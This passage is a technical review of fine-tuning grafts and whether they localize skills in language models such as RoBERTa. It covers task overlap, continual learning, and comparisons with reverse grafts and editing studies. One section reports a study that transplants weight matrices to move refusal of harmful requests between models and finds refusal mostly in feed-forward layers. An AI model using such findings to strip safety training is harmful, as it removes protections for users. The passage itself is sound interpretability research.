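A negative value means that the graft does worse than the pretrained model. The same relative gain can represent very different gains in accuracy points on different tasks. Based on the single-task results, one point of accuracy is about 7 percent of the gain on SST-2 but less than 3 percent on QNLI, where the pretrained model starts near chance.

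### Which tasks a region helps

Each region mainly helps its own task and a few related ones. The regions for the sentiment tasks SST-2 and CR help with each other's task, as do the regions for the entailment tasks SNLI and MNLI.

Some results are harder to explain. The region for MRPC (paraphrases in news sentences) helps with QQP (duplicate questions), but the region for QQP doesn't help with MRPC. The region for QNLI also helps with QQP, which the researchers attribute to both tasks having questions in their input. Shared answer words could contribute too, since the answer choices for QNLI, QQP and MRPC are all "Yes" and "No". But QQP and MRPC have the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain why the help goes only one way. The scoring might explain it, because always answering yes scores about 80 on MRPC, so the pretrained model may start close to the multi-task model's score. A small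 loss of points would then cancel the whole relative gain.

A region's small effect on unrelated tasks is unsurprising, since random grafts of 8,500 weights, chosen without regard to a task, had already hardly affected performance on it. But the result is evidence against the idea that the model improved on all eight tasks mainly through a common change, such as learning to use prompts better. If it had, any task's region should have helped with most of the others.

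The regions also share few weights. Panigrahi and colleagues measure overlap by dividing the number of shared weights by the size of one region, so the result depends on which region they use. If regions of 8,000 and 2,000 weights share 200, the overlap is 2.5 percent of the first and 10 percent of the second. Regions for similar tasks, such as SST-2 and CR, overlap slightly more than others.

He and colleagues found a similar pattern in regions containing 1 percent of the weights, taken from separately fine-tuned models. For most pairs of tasks, the shared weights made up less than 5 percent of the weights in the two regions combined. Two random regions of that size would overlap by about 0.5 percent, so even a small overlap can be well above chance. Pairs of sentiment tasks overlapped by more than 10 percent, and fine-tuning had moved their shared weights in nearly the same direction.

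Two tasks can need the same skills even when their regions overlap little. The regions for SST-2 and CR share few weights, but each improves performance on the other's task. Different sets of weights can evidently improve sentiment classification in the same model.

### The effect of the starting mask

The regions are separate partly because each search starts with an empty base mask. Panigrahi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a base mask shared by all eight tasks, containing the 0.001 or 0.01 percent of weights that moved most during multi-task fine-tuning. The larger the base mask, the more the regions overlapped. Each region still helped mainly its own task and similar ones, but this pattern weakened.

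Some of this is automatic, because the regions share every weight of the base mask that the searches don't remove. At 0.01 percent, the base mask is already as large as a region in the single-task experiments. The weights that moved most in training on eight tasks probably also help with several of them. With an empty base mask, a search includes such a weight only if it helps enough with one particular task. The searches therefore show that the multi-task model contains fairly separate regions that work, but not that it uses separate weights for each task. The optimizer seems to matter less here, since a multi-task model trained with AdamW gave similar results.

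### Joining regions

If each region carries one skill, copying several regions should give a model with several skills. This could easily fail, because each region was chosen to work with all weights outside it at their pretrained values.

Panigrahi and colleagues tested five groups of tasks. For each group, they copied every weight in at least one task's region. The resulting models kept around 70 percent of the gain on the group's tasks and on related tasks, but not on unrelated tasks. Ten more gradient steps on the joined mask, using the combined loss of the group's tasks, raised this to around 80 percent. These steps changed which weights the graft copied, but not the fine-tuned values.

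Keeping only 70 percent of the gain is a considerable loss. Judging from the single-task scores, it would mean about 77 percent accuracy on QNLI, compared with 88 percent for the fine-tuned model. Joining probably didn't cause all of that loss, since even a single-task graft keeps only about nine-tenths of the gain on most sentence-pair tasks.

The researchers see joining as a way to get a model for any combination of tasks. Eight tasks have 255 possible combinations, and joining would replace 255 rounds of fine-tuning with one round and eight masks. They consider the approach promising for small numbers of tasks. Earlier work had combined sparse updates, but trained them for that purpose. *Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2021) selects the weights that change most in fine-tuning, then trains only those again from their pretrained values. It does this separately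 for a task and for a language so that the two updates can be added together.

### Learning tasks one after another

Often the tasks arrive one at a time, and the model has to learn each without returning to the earlier data. Ordinary fine-tuning then tends to overwrite what the model learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Panigrahi and colleagues used regions to prevent this:

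1. For each task, fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model and learn the task's region.
2. When the task's turn comes in the sequence, train only those weights in its region that no earlier task has claimed.
3. Record which task each trained weight belongs to.
4. To test the model on a task, use the trained values for that task's region and all earlier ones, and return every other weight to its pretrained value.

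In the invented network with six weights, suppose the first task's region is weights 3 and 6, and the second task's region is weights 2 and 3. Training on the first task changes weights 3 and 6. Training on the second changes only weight 2, because weight 3 was already trained on the first. For a test on the first task, weight 2 returns to its pretrained value. For a test on the second task, all three weights keep their trained values.

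The first task therefore always runs on exactly the model that existed when its training ended, so the procedure rules out forgetting by design. What the experiment can show is how much accuracy the restrictions cost. The researchers trained RoBERTa-base on QNLI, then AGNews, then SST-2, with 4,096 examples per class. The table adds their earlier results for region re-training, in which each task has its own region and its own copy of the pretrained model:

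| Method | QNLI | AGNews | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, full fine-tuning | 88.0 | 93.1 | 92.1 | 91.1 |
| Separate models, region re-training | 87.4 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 90.3 |
| In sequence, full fine-tuning | 67.5 | 87.6 | 92.0 | 82.4 |
| In sequence, with regions | 86.5 | 90.8 | 92.5 | 89.9 |

With ordinary sequential training, the model loses 20.5 points on QNLI, more than half of what it had gained. With regions, it loses only 1.5 points. On the newer tasks, using regions lowers the score by only 2.3 points on AGNews and does not lower it on SST-2.

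However, separately re-trained regions do just as well without any sequence. The sequential procedure can rebuild the right model only if the task of each test example is known, which Panigrahi and colleagues call its major disadvantage. But if the task is known, one can also store a separate region of at most 68 kilobytes for each task, so that the tasks never interact. Training in sequence would be worthwhile if earlier tasks made later ones easier to learn, but these results show no clear sign of that.

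The test was also easy, with only three tasks, in a single order, that have little in common. Similar tasks would need more of the same weights, leaving fewer to train for later tasks. Testing a sequence such as SNLI, MNLI and RTE would show how serious this problem is.

### Later work on forgetting

He and colleagues keep one merged model, so they don't need to know the task. They merged RoBERTa models for SST-2 and CR, then added four more tasks one at a time. Each new task needed only its own fine-tuning and mask search. At every stage, the merged model did better than one trained on the tasks in sequence, and its lead over other merging methods grew with the number of tasks.

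A single model for everything can still forget, even if most of its weights keep their old values. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Model Tailor*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a model for images and text with about 7 billion weights, to write captions for the Flickr30k photographs. They then compared grafting with their own method, which also resets most of the weights but adjusts the remaining ones to make up for it. Both methods kept 10 percent of the fine-tuned weights:

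| Model | Flickr30k captions | Average of eight earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.5 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 77.1 | about 54 |
| Graft | 58.2 | 62.0 |
| *Model Tailor* | 75.4 | 60.2 |

The graft undoes about two-thirds of the forgetting but keeps only 74 percent of the gain on captions. The grafted region evidently affects more than captions. It also contains 10 percent of the weights, a thousand times the share in RoBERTa's graft, so a sparser graft might do less damage.

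The grafting mask is chosen using only the loss on the new task, so it can include weights that matter elsewhere. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, cite grafting as a precedent but account for the model's other uses. Their model, with 1.3 billion weights, replaces one feed-forward layer with a large table of memory slots and looks up a few of them for each word. For each batch, they train only the slots that are used heavily for that batch but rarely for ordinary text. This method doesn't require separate tasks or rebuilding the model at test time.

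After the model learned 1,000 facts, its score on unrelated questions fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 percent for full fine-tuning and 71 percent for LoRA. When the same number of memory slots were chosen only by their use in the batch, the model learned about as much but forgot more. The method only works for models built with such a memory.

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, use ordinary weights and a classifier to select which region each training example may change. Each of the six regions corresponds to a kind of thinking, such as analysis or evaluation, and they report that the regions overlap by less than 0.002 percent. Across 1.4 million instructions, their method had the highest average score on five tests among the methods compared. However, they chose the regions by the size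 of the gradients when the model labels an instruction with one of the six kinds, not when it carries out the instruction. The regions may therefore have more to do with telling the kinds apart than with carrying out the instructions, and Jiang and colleagues warn against treating the low overlap as proof of independent functions.

Choosing weights by their gradients can cause more forgetting than choosing them at random. In *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with LoRA on five subjects in sequence, changing only 10 percent of the entries in one of LoRA's two matrices. The loss on earlier subjects rose by an average of 0.45 when they trained the entries with the largest gradients and 0.29 when they trained random entries, which did better in all seven runs. Most of the difference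 came from medical questions, and the accuracy results were inconclusive. The model learned each new subject better with the large-gradient entries, so it may have forgotten more simply because training changed it more. The experiment used the same entries for all five subjects, so it doesn't test giving each subject a separate region.

Harder tasks may also be more difficult to separate. Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, fine-tuned Gemma3-1B on several tasks and measured the rank of the changes in each layer's first feed-forward matrix. The high-rank changes were in a limited group of layers for entailment and translation, but in nearly all layers for mathematics problems. All eight tasks in the grafting experiment involve labelling a short text. Nobody has tested whether a model trained on mathematics, translation and programming together would also have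 a small, separate region for each.

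## Does a working graft show where a skill is stored?

Panigrahi and colleagues call the aim of grafting "skill localization", meaning that it should find where a model keeps what it learned in fine-tuning. Getting from a working graft to a claim about location takes several more premises. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Copying the region onto the pretrained model gives most of the fine-tuned accuracy.
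2. The mask search found the skill in the update and did not create it.
3. The rest of the update is not enough for the skill without the region.
4. No other region of similar size would do as well.
5. Therefore, the skill is located in the region.

The evidence for the first premise is good, at least for RoBERTa-base models fine-tuned with SGD, but the next three premises don't follow from it. If a house has two staircases to the upper floor, showing that one of them works doesn't show that it is the only way up, or that closing it would stop people from getting upstairs.

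### Did the mask find the skill or create it?

Learning a mask is a form of training. It adjusts one number per weight to lower the loss on labelled examples, so it has as many adjustable numbers as full fine-tuning. It could in principle learn the task itself by picking useful changes out of an update that doesn't contain the skill.

Learning a mask can give a network a skill even if none of its weights are trained. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues filled image classifiers with random weights and, without training them, learned only which to keep and which to set to zero. A Wide ResNet-50 that kept 30 percent of its weights classified 73.3 percent of the ImageNet test photographs correctly, the same score as ResNet-34, a smaller network with fully trained weights. The random network had no such skill beforehand, so the mask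 must have created it.

*Rethinking Fine-Tuning* reports a similar result for pretrained models that answer questions about images. The method trains only a soft mask that scales down the frozen weights, so it uses no fine-tuned values. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the language model, the mask raised the score on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, from 5.7 to 59.5, compared with 58.3 for full fine-tuning. The starting score may have been low partly because the model gave answers in the wrong form, so the mask may have brought out abilities the model already had.

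These masks have far more freedom than the mask of a graft, which can select only 0.01 percent of the weights. One can measure this freedom by counting how many bits it takes to specify a mask. For 8,500 weights out of 85 million, the number is

log₂(number of possible regions) ≈ 8,500 × (log₂ 10,000 + log₂ e) ≈ 8,500 × (13.29 + 1.44) ≈ 125,000 bits

where 10,000 is the total number of weights divided by the number selected. A two-class task with 4,096 examples per class has 8,192 labels, which hold at most 8,192 bits. The choice of region alone could therefore record every training label 15 times over. In the 64-shot setting, with 128 labels, it could do so almost a thousand times.

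This is only an upper limit, since many masks lead to the same predictions and a short search can reach very few of them. Choosing 30 percent of the 69 million weights in Wide ResNet-50 takes about 61 million bits, nearly 500 times as many as a graft. Ramanujan and colleagues also found that accuracy was highest when they kept 30 to 70 percent of the weights and lowest near 0 and 100 percent. Their explanation is that the number of possible masks is largest at 50 percent. A graft keeps close to 0 percent, where learning by mask alone works worst. But it starts from a pretrained language model rather than random numbers, so the mask has much less to add.

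The search for the mask takes only 100 steps, but that doesn't rule out that it learned the task and so created the skill. Each step uses 1,024 examples, so the search processes 102,400 in total. In ordinary fine-tuning, training and test accuracy began to diverge within 3,000 steps of at most 8 examples each. That is at most 24,000 examples, less than a quarter of the number used in the search.

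Accuracy on new examples is better evidence, but it only rules out the possibility that the mask memorized the training labels. A mask that had done so would fail on the test set, whereas the QNLI graft answers 84.7 percent of the test questions correctly. The mask could still have learned the task in a way that carries over to new examples, as the masks over random weights did.

The graft also gives the same answer as the fine-tuned model on 88.9 percent of the QNLI examples, more than if their errors were independent. High agreement is expected if the mask only copied an existing skill, but it might also occur if the mask created a skill, since one created from the same labels in the same pretrained model could make many of the same mistakes.

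The most useful evidence may be that the same procedure found no good sparse graft in models fine-tuned with AdamW on a single task. If choosing a mask could create the skill from any large set of weight changes, the search should have succeeded with AdamW's changes too. This suggests that a working graft depends on the particular changes fine-tuning made. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the search settings may not have suited AdamW's changes.

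### A control with a shuffled update

A direct test would be to learn a mask over an update that can't contain the skill. Panigrahi and colleagues don't report such a test. The simplest version is to shuffle the changes within each weight matrix, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement.

Here is an invented example with six weights. The estimated change in loss is the loss gradient times the update, as in the mask search, and a negative number is an improvement:

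| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | −4 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | |
| Real update | 4 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | |
| Change in loss | −16 | −9 | −1 | −1 | −4 | −1 | −32 |
| Shuffled update | 2 | 1 | −3 | 4 | −1 | −1 | |
| Change in loss | −8 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

Copying the whole shuffled update would make the model slightly worse. But a mask that selects only weight 1 would lower the loss by 8, half as much as the best single weight from the real update. A search over 85 million weights would find many such chance matches. Only an experiment can show whether they could add up to a working graft, because that depends on how unevenly the gradients are spread.

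QNLI would suit this experiment because the pretrained model is right only about half the time. The researchers could shuffle the update and keep the model, examples and search settings the same. If masks over shuffled updates left accuracy near 51 percent, the skill in the real graft would have to come from fine-tuning. If accuracy reached 75 percent, the search alone could produce about 70 percent of the graft's gain.

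A stricter control would use an update from fine-tuning on an unrelated task, such as sorting news by topic. This update keeps the arrangement that fine-tuning produces, including any changes that help with prompts in general. Either control would take another 100 steps of mask training per run, and the unrelated-task control could reuse a model the researchers had already fine-tuned.

### Is the rest of the update enough without the region?

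To find out whether a region is necessary, one can turn the graft around. Starting from the fine-tuned model, one resets only the region to its pretrained values:

reverse graft = fine-tuned − mask × update

In the six-weight example used to define a graft, weights 3 and 6 would return to their pretrained values of 0.10 and 0.30, and the other four would keep their fine-tuned values. If accuracy fell to the pretrained model's level, the fine-tuned model would need the region made up of weights 3 and 6. If accuracy hardly changed, the changes to the other four weights would be enough for the skill, and the region would be one of several places where the skill could be found.

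Panigrahi and colleagues don't report this test, and their other results only hint at how it would turn out. On SST-2, the FISH graft keeps 90 percent of the gain while sharing only about one in six of its weights with the learned region. That suggests some redundancy, but the shared weights could be the ones that produce the gain.

Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that localizing skills could help with unlearning, which means removing an ability from a model. A region that is enough to produce a skill is useful for adding that skill to another copy of the pretrained model, but removing the skill requires a region that the model needs to perform it.

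### Switching weights in the middle of a sentence

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* does include reverse tests, for facts that a model learned in fine-tuning. A language model normally uses the same weights to process every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Dynamic weight grafting switches the weights between tokens, so the fine-tuned model processes some tokens and the pretrained model processes the others. Attention lets the model processing a later token use what either model computed for earlier ones.

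The researchers invented 1,000 facts about films and their actors. For each fact, they filled in templates to make five short articles and five questions with answers. They fine-tuned four models (GPT2-XL, Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3 and Gemma 1.1) on these texts, then gave each model sentences that named one actor and stopped just before the co-star's name. An answer counted as correct if the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

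Two positions mattered most, the first actor's name and the last token before the answer:

| Where the fine-tuned weights were used | Result |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Nearly as good as the fine-tuned model |
| Everywhere except these two | Near zero, like the pretrained model |
| Only one of the two | Sometimes enough, depending on the model and the sentence |
| Everywhere except the last token | Near zero, but much better in GPT2-XL |

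The researchers repeated the test with Gemma fine-tuned on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model. The two positions combined again nearly matched the fine-tuned model, and all the others combined did no better than the pretrained model.

The two positions together are therefore both sufficient and necessary for recalling these facts, but either one alone can be sufficient without being necessary. The model can attach the new fact to the actor's name when it reads the name, or look the fact up just before answering. Someone who tested only the last token and found that it worked might conclude that the model retrieves the fact there, and miss the other route. The RoBERTa experiments could lead to the same mistake because they test only whether a region is sufficient.

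However, both the test and its reverse use every weight of the fine-tuned model, only for different tokens. The results therefore show where in the text the model uses what it learned, but not whether a few thousand weights hold it.

The researchers did narrow down the weights involved at the last token, using a second model fine-tuned on the same kind of sentences but without the facts in the form the test required. In Gemma and Llama 3, giving this second model the first model's feed-forward and attention output matrices, at the last token only, recovered nearly all the accuracy. But those matrices still contain a large part of the model's weights.

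### Transplanting refusals

Tests with whole weight matrices also show why one can't predict the result of a reverse graft from the original graft. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied some matrices from RealSafe-R1-7B, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has the same architecture but lacks that training. They tested 100 harmful requests chosen because RealSafe refuses them and DeepSeek answers them. By design, then, DeepSeek refuses none of the requests before the transplant and would refuse all 100 after a complete one.

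| Weights copied from the safety-trained model | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Attention, all 28 layers | 8 |
| Feed-forward, all 28 layers | 61 |
| First half of the layers | 24 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 |
| Feed-forward, layers 8–11 | 13 |
| Feed-forward, all except layers 0–3 | 64 |

Almost all the weights outside the embeddings and the output layer are in the attention and feed-forward matrices. Copied separately, these two groups produce at most 69 refusals between them. At least 31 of the requests are therefore refused only when more than one part of the model is changed. Copying the two halves of the network separately gives nearly the same result, with at most 68 refusals between them.

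The feed-forward matrices therefore have no fixed share of the effect. Adding them to the model without safety training raises the number of refusals by 61, but leaving them out of the safety-trained model lowers it by about 92, from 100 to about 8. Attention likewise contributes about 8 refusals when added alone and 39 when added after the feed-forward matrices. A graft measures what a region adds when all other weights have their pretrained values, a reverse graft measures what it adds when they have their fine-tuned values, and the two results can differ greatly. The QNLI graft keeps 91 percent of the gain from fine-tuning, but resetting the same region in the fine-tuned model could remove almost none of that gain or almost all of it.

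Smaller parts interact as well. Zong and colleagues divided the feed-forward matrices into blocks of four layers and added one block at a time, always choosing the one that produced the most refusals. Layers 16–19 produced at most 7 refusals on their own but added 16 to the 13 from layers 8–11. Adding the last block, layers 0–3, reduced the total from 64 to 61.

A drop of 3 could be due to chance, especially since the procedure chose the blocks by their results on the same requests. But a second pair of models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, showed larger effects on sets of 30 requests. On one set, layers 20–23 produced no refusals on their own, but adding them last raised the number of refusals from 12 to 21. On another set, adding the same layers lowered the number from 8 to 4.

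Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is localized mainly in the feed-forward matrices, especially in layers 8–11. Their evidence for this is weaker than for interactions. In the DeepSeek model, the feed-forward matrices have roughly seven times as many weights as the attention matrices, so one would expect them to have a larger effect. Layers 8–11 were the best single block with 13 refusals, but layers 20–23 were close behind with 11. Stronger evidence for layers 8–11 is that the procedure selected them first on all three of its smaller sets of requests, for both pairs of models.

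As a side effect, the model refused 33 of 100 harmless requests when all the feed-forward matrices were copied, compared with 2 when only attention was copied. Copying a part of the network that is enough to produce one behavior can therefore transfer others too.

### Would another region do as well?

If many different regions worked equally well, calling one of them the location of the skill would be arbitrary. Research on reinforcement learning seems at first to show that many do. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained only a random 1 percent of the weights of small Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems or sort names. They drew 20 different random sets, and training nearly any one of them matched or beat training all the weights.

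The sets shared almost no weights. Their average Jaccard overlap, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was 0.005, as expected by chance.

Training only 0.05 percent of the weights matched or nearly matched full training. Scores dropped sharply at 0.01 percent (49,000 weights in the smaller model and 150,000 in the larger one), and training collapsed as the share approached 0.001 percent.

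Adewuyi and colleagues explain their result by saying that each training step needs to change the model in only a small number of directions. They estimate about 44 for the name-sorting task, and argue that almost any random set with more weights than that can produce the necessary change. This may explain why random sets work, but it doesn't explain why training failed with about 4,000 weights, nearly a hundred times as many as 44.

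Random sets can also work in supervised fine-tuning. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that training a random 0.001 percent of the weights in OPT-13b, a language model with 13 billion weights, gave results within 2 percent of training a hundred times as many. The random set still contained about 130,000 weights, 15 times as many as a RoBERTa graft.

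In both studies, smaller sets of trainable weights needed much higher learning rates. Adewuyi and colleagues used a rate 100 times as high for 1 percent of the weights as for the full model, and 1,000 to 4,000 times as high for 0.01 percent. The few trainable weights evidently have to change much more to make up for the ones that stay fixed.

So the random sets don't contradict the claim about grafts. Like BitFit, they show where a model could learn a skill, while a graft is supposed to show where one fine-tuning run put it. Suppose a number inside the network has to rise by 1 and depends on two weights. The input to weight A is 3 and the input to weight B is 1. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its input, so A moves by 0.3 and B by 0.1. A contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to the rise, and B contributes only 0.1. If training can change only B, B moves by 1.0 and produces the whole rise.

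Weight B can therefore carry the change, but it carries little of it in the model where both weights were free to move. In that model, a graft of A keeps 90 percent of the effect and a graft of B keeps 10 percent. A random graft fails for the same reason as the graft of B.

Testing whether a graft's region is unique would require searching the same fine-tuned model for another. After learning one mask, the researchers could learn a second that uses none of the same weights. If the second graft were as accurate, the skill would not be in one small region, and repeating the procedure would show how many separate regions there are. Panigrahi and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

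They do mention that regions learned from different training sets for the same task largely overlap, but give no figures. This suggests that the search isn't picking arbitrarily from a huge number of equally good regions. But the procedure is the same each time and starts from the weights that moved most, so it could keep returning to one region even if others would work equally well. Even if only one region worked, it would be unique only among sets of individual weights, and the same update might have a shorter description in terms of singular directions.

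### When a better edit removes the advantage

Work on editing language models shows that a location that seems special can easily turn out to be ordinary. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated an experiment on truthfulness with Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention layers. The original method trains a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. It then selects the 16 heads whose classifiers work best and adds a fixed list of numbers to those heads' outputs, which makes the model's answers more truthful.

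With this edit, the selected heads worked much better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed addition with a trained one, using a form of LoRA restricted to the chosen heads. Sets of 16 random heads then often worked as well as the selected heads, and about as well as training with access to all the model's heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective as the full set, and the classifiers had selected none of those five. The selected heads kept a slight advantage only on multiple-choice questions, which measure how the model rates given answers rather than what it writes.

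Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behavior. This applies only partly to grafts. Wang and Veitch fixed the location and trained the edit, so the training could create truthful behavior almost anywhere. In grafting, the values come from a finished fine-tuning run, and training only selects where to apply them. Those values can't adjust to suit a badly chosen region, so a graft's success is more informative. But without the control with a shuffled update, nobody knows how much training the location contributes to that success.

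Another study, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), shows that knowing where a model holds information may not help in changing it. The researchers examined 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, could state correctly. To locate each fact, they used a method called causal tracing. For a fact such as "Paris is in France", they added noise to the model's representation of "Paris" so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original internal values in a few neighboring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.

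Next, they edited one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. The edits didn't work better in layers where tracing had located the fact. In layer 6, the standard choice for editing, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

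The point is slightly weaker than these percentages suggest. The editing method succeeded more than 96 percent of the time in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

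They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. An edit in one layer can then override what the model has gathered in others. In their view, tracing does show where the model carries a fact, but that may not be the best place to change it.

The same distinction applies to a fine-tuned skill. Even if a graft's region accurately shows where SGD made its most useful changes, those weights may be a poor choice to edit when correcting or removing the skill later.
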